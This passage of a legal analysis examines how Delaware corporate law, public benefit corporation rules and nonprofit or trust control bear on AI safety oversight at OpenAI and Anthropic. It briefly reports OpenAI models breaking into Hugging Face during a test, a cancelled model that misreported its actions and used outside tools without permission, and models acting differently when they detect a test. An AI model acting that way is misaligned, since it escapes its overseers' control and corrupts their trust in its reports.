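The committee's members are part-time directors, and the review found no public sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. A few full-time engineers who reported to Kolter and could inspect test logs themselves would probably help more than another legal power. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. In August the company also announced new safeguards and an update to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, and took steps to slow training in the meantime.

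OpenAI acted on the separate-director condition. Before September it had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but it put them on both boards. They also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. On September 9, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, and the Foundation linked his appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general.

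His appointment satisfies Delaware's condition, which requires two Foundation directors who are not on the PBC's board. California's wording is less clear because it refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director". Read strictly, this could mean that someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 had to leave the PBC's board. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. An attorney general would have little reason to insist on the strict reading, since a new director with no history on the PBC's board is probably more independent.

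Christiano is also unlikely to be complacent. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable, and he asks outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they can verify. The PBC's annual public report could help them do so. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and the review asked OpenAI to use it to explain the committee's work and resources.

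State officials have responded to the Hugging Face break-in, but mostly under other laws. In August, State Attorneys General (2026) told OpenAI in a letter to preserve its records and raised possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law. Bonta has opened his own investigation and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The laws he mentioned, on matters such as data security and antitrust, would apply equally to a company with no nonprofit parent. He could go further by using his power over the charity to ask whether the Foundation's directors had supervised the PBC properly.

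### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

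It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee played any part. Jain works for the company, and her explanation is consistent with staff withdrawing the model before the committee had to decide. The committee might instead have asked for the delay, or approved a decision that management had already made. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release for safety, but not that the nonprofit made it do so. The committee's existence could still have influenced the decision, since managers may not submit a model they expect it to reject.

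### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its share prospectus to the US securities regulator in mid-2026, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By December the expected date was the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had lowered both targets because investors were less interested than it had hoped.

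At that valuation, a stockholder must own about $25 billion of stock to sue over the balancing requirement. If OpenAI listed its shares, that threshold would fall to $2 million, as it did at Anthropic. Investors who thought OpenAI too cautious could then afford to challenge the mission-only clause.

Selling new shares would not by itself weaken the Foundation's power to appoint directors, which comes from its Class N stock. But it would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the ordinary stock, making it easier for other investors to gather the two-thirds vote needed to remove directors. Bankers or large investors might also ask for changes to the Class N rights before a listing. The Foundation could refuse, but if it wanted to agree to a serious reduction in those rights, it would first have to notify the attorneys general. The share offering would be one of the largest in history, and they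 would have about three weeks to decide whether to oppose it.

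## How would the Court of Chancery judge an AI company's board?

The Court of Chancery would look mainly at how the directors reached their decision, and much less at whether the decision was good. Its judges, a chancellor and several vice chancellors, specialise in business disputes. They know how directors behave when large sums are at stake, but have no special expertise in AI. They sit without a jury, and lawyers use their written opinions to advise other boards, so a single case about an AI company could change how boards across the industry keep minutes.

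The court can act fast. When Twitter sued in July 2022 to make Elon Musk complete his purchase of the company, the court scheduled the trial for October. A stockholder who wanted to stop a dangerous release could ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the release until the judge decided the case. The stockholder would have to show a reasonable probability of winning and a threat of harm that money could not repair. The threat of harm would be fairly easy to show if the company planned to publish the model for anyone to download, but a reasonable probability of winning would be much harder to show.

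### The first decision about a PBC's directors

Delaware had allowed PBCs for 13 years before one of its judges ruled on their directors' duties. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that there was no direct case law until July 29, 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the suit over MPower Financing. His opinion, *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (Cook, 2026), appears to be the only Delaware decision that applies section 365. Cook ruled on the complaint alone, so no Delaware judge has yet heard evidence and decided whether a board struck a lawful balance.

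MPower lends to international students who want to study in the United States. In January 2025 it was about to break a promise to its lenders that it would hold at least $17 million in cash. The day before the deadline, two of those lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, offered $20 million. In return they wanted the right to convert nearly $109 million of debt into stock at $2.04 a share, a conversion price that later rose to $2.25. MPower's last funding round, in 2021, had valued the stock at $15.50 a share. Converting the debt would raise the two funds' combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent.

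The board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no ties to the funds. The committee hired its own lawyers and bankers and invited rival offers, due nine days later. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to object and ask for a vote, but the committee approved the deal without one. Stockholders who together owned nearly 30 percent of the company then sued the three directors for breach of duty, and the funds for helping them.

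Cook held that section 365(b) protected the committee. The plaintiffs had conceded that its members were disinterested, so the main dispute was whether they were informed. The plaintiffs alleged only that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal. Cook replied that a PBC's directors must inform themselves about all three interests in the balancing requirement, and that price concerns just one of them. The plaintiffs later argued that the committee had not balanced anything, but they had left this out of their complaint. They had also never used section 220 to ask for the records that might have proved it.

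Read literally, this part of the opinion would make it very hard to sue over AI safety. If plaintiffs must show that directors were uninformed about all three interests, a board could study its revenue forecasts closely, never read the safety results, and still be protected. Cook probably did not mean this, because directors cannot balance an interest they know nothing about. The law firm Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) draws the narrower lesson that a complaint about price alone may fail. A later judge could easily limit the passage to such complaints.

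Cook also read the phrase "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" as a test for waste, which requires that the company received essentially nothing for what it gave. MPower had received money it badly needed, so the deal passed. This test suits a financing, where one can compare what the company gave with what it got, but it suits an AI release badly because most of the harm may fall on outsiders. Even a board that released a model it believed would help terrorists could point to some revenue. A plaintiff in such a case should argue that waste is only one example of a decision no sensible person would approve.

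The ruling also protects people who put pressure on a board. Section 365(b) treats protected directors as having satisfied their duties, so no one else can be liable for assisting a breach by those directors, and the claim against the two funds failed too. A cloud supplier that pushed an AI company to release a model early would be protected in the same way.

In light of the case, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) advises boards to record in their minutes that they considered each interest, and the law firm Akerman gives similar advice. Boards will probably do this whether or not they thought hard about the public benefit, so judges will have to work out which minutes describe a real discussion.

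### Whose losses count?

*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a Court of Chancery decision about Meta, held that the directors of an ordinary company do not have to consider the harm it does to the rest of the economy, even when its own stockholders suffer from it.

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued that most of the company's public investors are what Alexander calls "universal owners", whose other holdings lose value if Meta damages the economy. Institutions held 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded shares. McRitchie cited internal reports that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. He compared the $5 billion that Meta said it had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent buying back stock in 2021. He argued that directors owed duties to stockholders as owners of the whole market, and that Mark Zuckerberg's large holding in Meta gave him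 a conflict of interest.

Laster dismissed the case. He held that directors owe duties to stockholders as investors in the particular company those directors serve. He wrote that McRitchie "has rediscovered the concept of externalities", and he pointed to regulation and taxes as ways to deal with them.

A pension fund therefore could not sue an ordinary AI developer on the ground that its model might damage the banks and hospitals in the fund's portfolio. At a PBC, the fund could argue that those banks and hospitals are "materially affected" by the model, so the board has to weigh their interests, but the fund would still have to overcome section 365(b).

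McRitchie wanted to force directors to reduce externalities. Whether directors may choose to reduce them is a separate question. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), published on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, calls the result unsurprising but raises the concern that Laster's broad wording casts doubt on directors' freedom to make that choice.

Laster also wrote that a charter can tailor directors' duties, and that founders who agreed with McRitchie could use one to point directors towards the interests of diversified investors. OpenAI could cite this to defend its rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding about safety. But Meta's charter had no such provision, so Laster did not have to decide how far a charter can tailor those duties, and he was not discussing section 365.

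### What the board has to watch

Directors can also breach their duties by not paying attention. Under *Caremark*, they act in bad faith if they completely fail to set up a reporting system or consciously ignore red flags, according to *Why Mission Critical Risks Create Liability for Corporate Directors*, a guide by the law firm Thompson Coburn. Plaintiffs seldom win these cases. Showing that a reporting system works badly is not enough to prove bad faith, which Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes as a sustained failure of oversight or a conscious disregard of a known risk.

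The best-known successful oversight suits involve products that killed people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Both courts decided only whether the suits could continue, not whether the directors were liable. Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million. An $8 billion oversight claim against Meta's directors and officers reached trial on July 16, 2025, and the parties settled the next day. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, thinks it may have been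 the first such trial of a public company director in Delaware's history.

Judges expect the most from directors when a risk is "mission critical". Harvard's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* notes that Delaware courts have given no clear test for which risks qualify. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 2026. Still, it is hard to see how a frontier developer could deny that dangerous models are a mission critical risk. The risk is about as central to Anthropic as listeria is to an ice cream maker like Blue Bell, and Anthropic has acknowledged it much more often than Blue Bell acknowledged listeria.

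For such a company, an adequate system would probably start with a board committee that meets on a fixed schedule. The staff who test models for dangerous capabilities would report their results to the committee before each major release and at set points during training. They would also have to report serious incidents within a fixed time, and the head of safety could approach the committee without going through the chief executive. The system should cover models that are still being tested, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Scattered safety teams would not be enough, because boards need a view of AI risk across the whole enterprise, as Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, another law firm guide, warns.

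A judge would assess the directors' conduct, not the quality of the tests. Pierluigi Matera's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that directors must make a sustained, good-faith effort to understand and check the system they rely on. They may rely on competent experts, but not blindly. This matters for companies that use AI to monitor other AI. If a board learned that its models behave differently when they detect a test, and never asked whether the test results could still be trusted, it would have a weak defense.

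An oversight claim would still be hard to win, as OpenAI's July 2026 incident shows. The Foundation had a safety committee, so a plaintiff would struggle to argue that OpenAI had no oversight system at all. There is also no public evidence that directors knew about the early warnings, so it would be difficult to prove that they ignored them. The executives responsible for testing might be more exposed to such a claim. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have oversight duties within their own areas of responsibility.

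### Breaking a safety law

Directors have wide freedom to take lawful risks but almost none to break the law on purpose. In 2009 Chancellor Chandler dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have noticed the danger in subprime mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is not bad faith. But a board may not decide to break a law because the fine is smaller than the profit. In another article listed by the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Robert Rhee treats a knowing violation of law as its own form of bad faith, separate from a failure of oversight.

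Suppose a state requires developers to report their safety tests before releasing a powerful model, with a $1 million fine for failing to do so. A board skips the report because launching a month earlier will earn $1 billion. The directors could not defend the decision by arguing that the profit exceeded the fine, and the charter clause that usually shields directors from damages would not cover a knowing violation. If the law were unclear and they had followed careful legal advice, they probably would not have broken it knowingly.

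AI safety laws therefore affect stockholder suits against directors as well as imposing fines. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, was designed to make large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Once a law like this applies, a stockholder can point to the rule the directors chose to break instead of having to persuade a judge that a risk was unreasonable. The law also gives the board specific requirements to monitor, much as food and aviation rules did in the earlier cases.

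A PBC's directors might invoke section 365(b) to defend an illegal release, since the decision can be informed, disinterested and profitable. A court would almost certainly reject this defense, because the section was meant to protect boards that balance competing interests, and Delaware has never let a corporation choose lawbreaking as a business strategy.

### A delay that costs $3 billion

Suppose a listed AI company has a new model that would earn $3 billion in its first 90 days. The safety staff estimate a 5 percent chance that criminals will use it in an attack that costs $80 billion. The company would bear $20 billion of this through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the other $60 billion. The staff could remove the danger with 90 more days of work. The board decides to wait, and the company permanently loses the $3 billion because rivals take the customers.

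Waiting costs the company $3 billion and saves it an average of $1 billion (5 percent of $20 billion), so stockholders are $2 billion worse off on average. It also saves everyone else an average of $3 billion (5 percent of $60 billion), which brings the total savings to $4 billion, $1 billion more than the delay costs.

If the company is an ordinary corporation, a stockholder could challenge the delay in a derivative suit. The outcome would depend largely on what the directors had written down. If the minutes record the directors' view that the delay protects the company's reputation and its relations with regulators, the suit would almost certainly fail. The stockholder could cite the $2 billion, but under the business judgment rule the judge would not redo the calculation. The estimates are also so uncertain that a rational director could think the danger to the company was three times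 as large, enough to justify the delay.

A competent lawyer would not let an ordinary board write that it expected stockholders to lose $2 billion and accepted the loss for the sake of the public. A similar admission hurt craigslist's directors. A stockholder could argue that the directors had knowingly pursued something other than the company's value, which would be bad faith, and the claim might well survive a motion to dismiss.

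Suppose the informed, disinterested board of a public benefit corporation approves a delay that costs the company $3 billion. A stockholder, who now needs $2 million of stock to sue over how the board balanced competing interests, would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have approved the delay. None of this is true here. A claim of waste would also fail because, although the company got nothing from a customer in exchange for the $3 billion, it avoided a possible $20 billion loss and served the purpose in its charter.

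The stockholder would have a stronger case if the directors had never asked what the delay would cost, because they could not then have balanced stockholders' financial interests against anything else. Even so, the likely remedy would be an order to reconsider, and it would probably come too late. Cook refused to expedite the MPower case, and almost a year passed between the complaint and his decision. After a similar wait, the model in this example would have been on sale for about nine months.

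### The same model, released despite warnings

Now suppose the directors receive the same estimates and release the model on schedule. The company earns its $3 billion, and then the attack happens. A stockholder with enough stock to sue over how the directors balanced stockholders' interests against the public's brings every claim the facts allow.

| What the stockholder can show | Ordinary corporation | PBC |
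|---|---|---|
| The directors discussed the warnings and released the model anyway | Fails under the business judgment rule | Fails under section 365(b) |
| They considered the risk to the company but ignored the risk to outsiders | Fails | May survive, but damages are unlikely |
| They never asked for the test results | Survives only if they were grossly negligent, and the charter clause normally bars damages | May survive, but damages are unlikely |
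| Most of them would get a bonus if the model launched on time | Probably survives | Probably survives, because section 365(b) does not protect them |
| The company had no system for bringing safety warnings to the board | May survive, with damages possible | May survive, with damages possible |
| They knew that the release broke a safety law | Probably survives, with damages possible | Probably survives, with damages possible |

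The PBC form makes the most difference when directors ignore the risk to outsiders. An ordinary board has no duty to consider outsiders, but a PBC board that ignores them fails to meet part of section 365(a)'s requirements. If the stockholder sued before the release, a judge could order the directors to consider the danger. They could then meet, weigh all three interests properly and release the same model two weeks later. The order would still have some value, because directors with private doubts would have to decide whether to go on record as approving the release.

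After the release, a plaintiff has little left to win. In *Drakes Landing*, Cook thought a plaintiff might conceivably prove bad faith by showing that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the interests. But he noted that section 365(c) would normally prevent damages for such a failure if the directors had no conflict of interest.

A stockholder who cares about safety has a better chance with an oversight claim or a claim about lawbreaking. Because neither is a suit to enforce the balance, one share is enough to bring it, although the other rules for derivative suits still apply. Section 365(b) also protects directors only for "a decision", and directors who never set up a reporting system may not have made one. Stockholders of ordinary corporations can bring both claims too, so the most useful lawsuits about AI safety may not depend on PBC status.

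### When someone offers to buy the company

Suppose an AI company's shares trade at $100 and a rival offers $150 in cash. The rival plans to dismiss the safety team and release everything the company has been holding back.

Even an ordinary board does not have to sell the company. In 2011 Chandler let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas company, keep a poison pill in place against a cash offer that they sincerely thought was too low. But a board that privately considered $150 generous could not honestly claim that the offer was too low. Once the board decided to sell for cash, *Revlon* would require it to seek the best price, whatever the buyer planned to do with the models.

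Scholars had expected courts to treat PBCs differently. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote in 2014 that the PBC statute makes clear that *Revlon* does not apply. Alexander and his co-authors were more cautious that year. They thought a court might let directors decide how to divide value between stockholders and the public, but still examine whether the directors had made a reasonable effort to get as much total value as they could.

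Cook quoted both articles and agreed with Strine that a PBC's directors have no duty to get the highest price, because such a duty would contradict section 365(a). But he added that a sale of control still tempts directors to act badly, so judges might apply what he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, asking whether the directors' balancing fell within a range of reasonableness. He did not decide whether this test applies, or whether it would also govern how well informed the directors must be under section 365(b).

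The difference could matter if a second buyer offered $140 and promised to keep the safety team. An ordinary board that had decided to sell would have to take the $150. A PBC's board could choose either, or refuse both. Under the ordinary reading of section 365(b), its choice would only need to be informed, disinterested and not waste. Under enhanced scrutiny, a judge might also ask whether the board had tried to get $145 from the friendlier buyer, and whether it had reason to believe the promise, since a buyer who owns all the stock can drop it after the sale.

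*Drakes Landing* involved a deal the directors wanted. No Delaware court has decided how far a PBC's board may go to defeat a deal it opposes. The public benefit should count as a proper reason for a poison pill, since the charter names it and investors knew about it when they bought stock. Judges would still want evidence that the directors were protecting the mission and not their jobs. At most listed companies, the bidder could also ask stockholders to replace the board. This would not work at Anthropic, where the founders and the trust control the board elections, or at OpenAI, where the Foundation appoints the directors.

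Ordinary boards also gained some protection in 2025, when the legislature amended section 144, which covers ordinary corporations as well as public benefit corporations. Cook wrote that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the MPower claims under that section too. Greco and Guarnera conclude that it may now shield sales that would once have faced enhanced scrutiny, if disinterested directors approve them in good faith and without gross negligence. An ordinary board still has a duty to seek the best price, but stockholders may find it harder to win a case against one that doesn't.

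### Should the law require a safety committee?

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) studied OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and concluded that the special structures these companies had invented were full of conflicts. They propose amending corporate law to require a safety committee on every AI startup's board.

Requiring a committee would reach companies that neither have nor want a trust or nonprofit parent. The requirement has a precedent in listed companies' audit committees, which must have written charters and independent members. Akin Gump points out that such rules give directors a baseline. Directors who meet it can be fairly confident that nobody will accuse them of doing nothing. AI companies' directors have no such baseline, and a required committee could give them one.

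But the baseline might also shield directors from liability. A committee that met four times a year and read short summaries would give them a good defense to an oversight claim, even if it never changed a decision. The committee's members would also owe the same duties as the rest of the board, so at an ordinary corporation they could insist on safety only as far as it served the stockholders in the long run.

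A committee with a veto would be stronger, but it would raise an objection that Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, make about the existing structures at Anthropic and OpenAI. They argue that these companies take money from investors who want profits and then let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up. Having stockholders elect the committee would weaken the objection, but stockholders could then choose members who would never use the veto.

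It is also hard to decide which companies the rule should cover. "AI startup" could include five people building a scheduling app but leave out Google and Meta, which are not startups. A threshold based on a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it would make more sense.

Fan and Nguyen begin with the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, which is poor evidence for their remedy because a safety committee would have faced the same threat from employees as the nonprofit's board did. The board already had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and used it, but nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, so Altman was back within days.

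OpenAI's later experience is more encouraging because its safety committee has asked for delays without meeting resistance, though the committee did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

The strongest argument for a mandatory committee may be that it would create records. If the law required the committee to receive the full test results and vote before every major release, those results would become board materials, which a stockholder with a proper purpose could usually inspect under section 220.

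## How does the law treat those who control the board?

Whoever chooses a company's directors can influence almost everything it does. The trust and the founders share that power at Anthropic, and the Foundation holds it at OpenAI. Under Delaware law, holders of this power have duties that other investors do not.

Ordinary stockholders can vote as selfishly as they like. *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control* (Pollman and Will, 2025) explains that they generally owe no fiduciary duties to the company or to each other. Controlling stockholders do owe such duties, because they can use the board to enrich themselves at everyone else's expense. Suppose founders own 2 percent of a company but hold most of the votes, and the company buys another business from them for $1 billion more than it is worth. The founders gain $1 billion and lose only $20 million through their shares. Courts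 have therefore usually reviewed a controller's conflicted deals for entire fairness, their strictest standard.

Anyone with a majority of the votes is clearly a controller, but judges have disagreed about smaller holders. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), judges in the functional school would find control at low levels of voting power if a holder also had other kinds of influence. Those in the formal school looked for power equivalent to a majority owner's and treated one-third of the votes as the practical minimum. In 2025 the legislature sided with the formal school.

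### What Senate Bill 21 changed

The Delaware General Assembly rewrote section 144 of the DGCL, which governs conflicts of interest, in Senate Bill 21. Under the new definition, a person is a controlling stockholder if any of the following is true:

- The person holds most of the votes in general elections of directors, or most of the votes for directors who form a majority of the board.
- The person has a right, by contract or otherwise, to have nominees of his or her own choosing elected to a majority of the board.
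- The person holds at least one-third of those votes and has managerial authority over the company, which together give the same power as a majority owner's.

According to Faegre Drinker (2026), several people can also form a "control group" if an agreement or understanding among them gives them this power together.

The legislature also created safe harbors, procedures that protect a conflicted deal from challenge. A controller's deal now qualifies if either a committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested stockholders approve it. Delaware case law had required both approvals before a court would apply the business judgment rule. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, both are still necessary when a controller takes the company private by buying out the other stockholders. A court can still uphold a deal that used neither procedure if the defendants prove it was fair.

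The committee needs at least two members and the power to reject the deal, and it must act in good faith and without gross negligence. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Legislature Codifies Safe Harbors for Controller Transactions and Moderates Inspection Demands* notes that the committee no longer needs the power to hire its own advisers. Dropping this requirement seems a mistake for AI companies, since a committee reviewing a sale of model technology to a controller might depend entirely on the controller's engineers.

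The stockholder vote is also easier to win than before, because only the votes cast are counted. If disinterested investors hold 1,000 shares and vote 400 of them, 201 votes are enough. Open Casebook doubts that such a vote reliably shows the approval an independent buyer or seller would have needed.

Similar rules cover deals in which a director or officer has a personal interest. BCLP's *Delaware Adopts Safe Harbors for Conflicted Transactions* explains that disinterested directors can approve these deals if they know the material facts. But in one merger case on the Delaware Courts website, a judge refused to apply the safe harbors at an early stage because the board might have been grossly negligent and the stockholders misinformed. The judge still dismissed most of the directors from the case because they had no conflict and were protected from damages by the company's charter.

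Controllers no longer owe money damages for breaching the duty of care. Corporate charters have long been able to give directors this protection, but not controllers. Section 144 now protects controllers automatically, with similar exceptions, such as disloyalty and bad faith. A trust or nonprofit parent that carelessly appointed a bad director would therefore owe no damages for that carelessness.

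### Rutledge v. Clearway

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the safe harbors on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC*. The plaintiff brought a derivative suit over the conduct of a company's chief executive and majority stockholder, according to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*. The Court of Chancery then asked the Supreme Court to decide two constitutional questions. Justice Traynor wrote the unanimous opinion for the full court (Paul Weiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*, February 27, 2026).

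The plaintiff mainly argued that Delaware's constitution guarantees the Court of Chancery its traditional power to hear fiduciary cases, and that the legislature had taken away part of this power by ruling out both injunctions and damages. The justices disagreed, holding that the court can still hear these cases and that the legislature may change the rules the court applies in them. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* describes the safe harbors as a legitimate exercise of legislative authority on this reasoning.

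The amendments also apply to deals made before they were enacted. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports that the justices rejected the argument that this unconstitutionally eliminated claims stockholders already had. Only suits pending by February 17, 2025 are exempt. Stockholders therefore cannot count on keeping the remedies that existed when they invested, and this presumably includes stockholders of PBCs.

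### Who counts as a controller?

The OpenAI Foundation is the easiest case. It alone can appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, so it is a controlling stockholder even though it owns only about a quarter of the ordinary stock. Other investors' limited power to remove directors doesn't change this.

Anthropic's Founder LLC almost certainly qualifies too. It has 50.1 percent of the general vote, and the statute covers anyone who has either a majority of that vote or the power to elect most of the board. The majority is enough even though this vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. No single founder controls the LLC, but a plaintiff could argue that the seven founders are a control group because their agreement determines how the LLC votes.

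The Long-Term Benefit Trust is harder to classify. Anthropic tells investors that the directors elected by Class T stock will make up a majority of the board. The trust owns all of that stock, so it appears to meet the definition. Its best counterargument is that it needs the nominating committee's consent to choose one of those directors, and therefore controls only three seats. That would probably defeat a claim that the trust can fill a majority of the board with people of its own choosing. The argument is weaker against the part of the definition based on votes, because only the trust votes for these directors. Anthropic's status as a "controlled company" is a Nasdaq category and would not bind a Delaware judge.

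| Holder | Power over the board | Controlling stockholder? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints every director | Yes |
| Founder LLC (Anthropic) | 50.1% of the vote that elects three of seven directors | Almost certainly |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | All the votes for four of seven directors, but needs consent for one | Probably |
| Microsoft (OpenAI) | About 27% of the stock at the restructuring, with no power to appoint directors | No |
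| Amazon and Google (Anthropic) | Almost no votes | No |

Anthropic could thus have two controlling stockholders who disagree. If a judge decided that the trust did not meet Section 144's definition of a controlling stockholder, a plaintiff might argue that it was still one under older case law. Some law professors believe that such a stockholder can still be a controller, but Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) calls this claim "jaw-dropping". The professors' view is hard to defend because, under Section 144, nobody is a controlling stockholder without meeting its criteria.

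The definition leaves out the companies that may have the most practical leverage over an AI developer. A cloud provider could threaten to withhold computing power unless the developer released a model early, and would owe the developer's stockholders no fiduciary duties as long as it had few votes. Claims against alleged controllers without a majority were difficult even before the amendments applied. Foley & Lardner's *Guilbeau v. Footprint Int'l Holdco, Inc* (2026) describes a suit over a financing that greatly diluted existing stockholders. Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the claims against the alleged controller, which had less than a majority, but let some claims against the directors continue.

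### When a controller wants a mission and not money

Section 144 applies to deals between a company and its controller, and to decisions that give the controller a "financial or other benefit" that stockholders generally do not share. Most decisions about AI safety fall into neither category, so the section does not cover them.

Suppose the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee stops a release that would have earned $4 billion. The Foundation receives nothing from the company and loses money on its stock in it. The Foundation's mission is also the purpose in the PBC's charter, so progress towards it is hard to describe as a private gain, though a stockholder might argue that it is an "other benefit". Anthropic's trust could defend a delay in the same way, although it bears none of the cost. Delaware courts have not decided the question, but they would probably not treat a sincere attempt to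 serve the charter's purpose as self-dealing.

It would be different if the Foundation asked the PBC for $2 billion of free computing power for medical research. This would be a deal between the company and its controller, and other stockholders would bear roughly three-quarters of the cost. The research might be an excellent use of the computers, and a PBC's board may give weight to that. But directors who sit on both boards would be deciding whether one organisation they serve should give something valuable to the other. A court might well find that they were not disinterested, in which case section 365(b) would not protect them.

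OpenAI could use a safe harbor, but it might struggle to find two PBC directors who do not also serve the Foundation. It could instead ask its other stockholders to approve the gift, or be ready to prove in court that the terms were fair. Having more directors who sit only on the PBC's board would make this easier.

A controller can also claim to serve a mission while protecting its own position. Anthropic's founders, for example, might ask for permanent control on the grounds that only they could be trusted with powerful AI. Even if they believed this, section 144 would apply, because they would be asking for something no other stockholder would get.

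The law is less clear about a controller who simply votes. In a 2024 case about the retailer Sears Hometown, Laster held that a controller who uses its votes to change how a company is run must not harm the company or its minority stockholders knowingly or through gross negligence. If the trust replaced directors to stop a profitable release, a stockholder could cite this rule. The trust could reply that a PBC's interests include its public benefit, and that it acted to protect those interests. Even if a judge found the trustees grossly negligent, section 144 would now rule out damages for negligence alone.

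### Whom does a trustee's nominee serve?

A director elected by a special class of stock owes the same duties as every other director. Vas Narasimhan, whom the trust appointed to Anthropic's board, must serve the company and all its stockholders and balance the three interests in section 365(a). He doesn't represent the trust the way a member of Congress represents a district.

In 2013, the Court of Chancery ruled on the sale of Trados, a translation software company. Venture capital funds held preferred stock and had placed their own people on the board, which sold the company for $60 million. The preferred stockholders received about $52 million, managers received the rest, and the common stockholders got nothing. Vice Chancellor Laster found that the directors had pursued the funds' interests and never considered the common stockholders. But he ruled for the directors because he concluded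 that the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale.

A director's position is most difficult when he or she also owes duties to the other side of a deal, which lawyers call being a dual fiduciary. In Counsel Stack's *James Wei v. Jesse Levinson*, a case about Amazon's purchase of the self-driving car company Zoox, stockholders accused Zoox's directors of having this conflict or of lacking independence in other ways. The directors who serve both OpenAI's PBC and its Foundation are dual fiduciaries whenever the two organisations bargain with each other. The trust chose Narasimhan, but he is not a trustee, so his selection alone does not give him this conflict. Under Section 144, nomination by an interested person is not by itself evidence of bias.

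If a listed company's board decides that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, a court also presumes that the director is disinterested, and a plaintiff needs strong and specific facts to show otherwise. *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments*, by Horvath, Siegel and Wang, reports that the Court of Chancery has already used this presumption outside the safe harbors.

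The trustees therefore cannot dictate how the directors they chose vote on a release. A director who followed such an order without thinking would not be making an informed decision.

### Can a company bind its board by contract?

A mission guardian could avoid this problem with a contract that requires the company to get the guardian's consent before acting. Until recently, it was unclear whether a Delaware board could agree to such a contract.

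Moelis & Company, an investment bank, made such an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, before it went public in 2014. The board needed his approval for a long list of actions, from issuing stock to hiring a new chief executive. A pension fund sued, and in February 2024 Laster struck down most of the agreement under section 141(a), because the company had limited the board's authority in a contract rather than in its charter.

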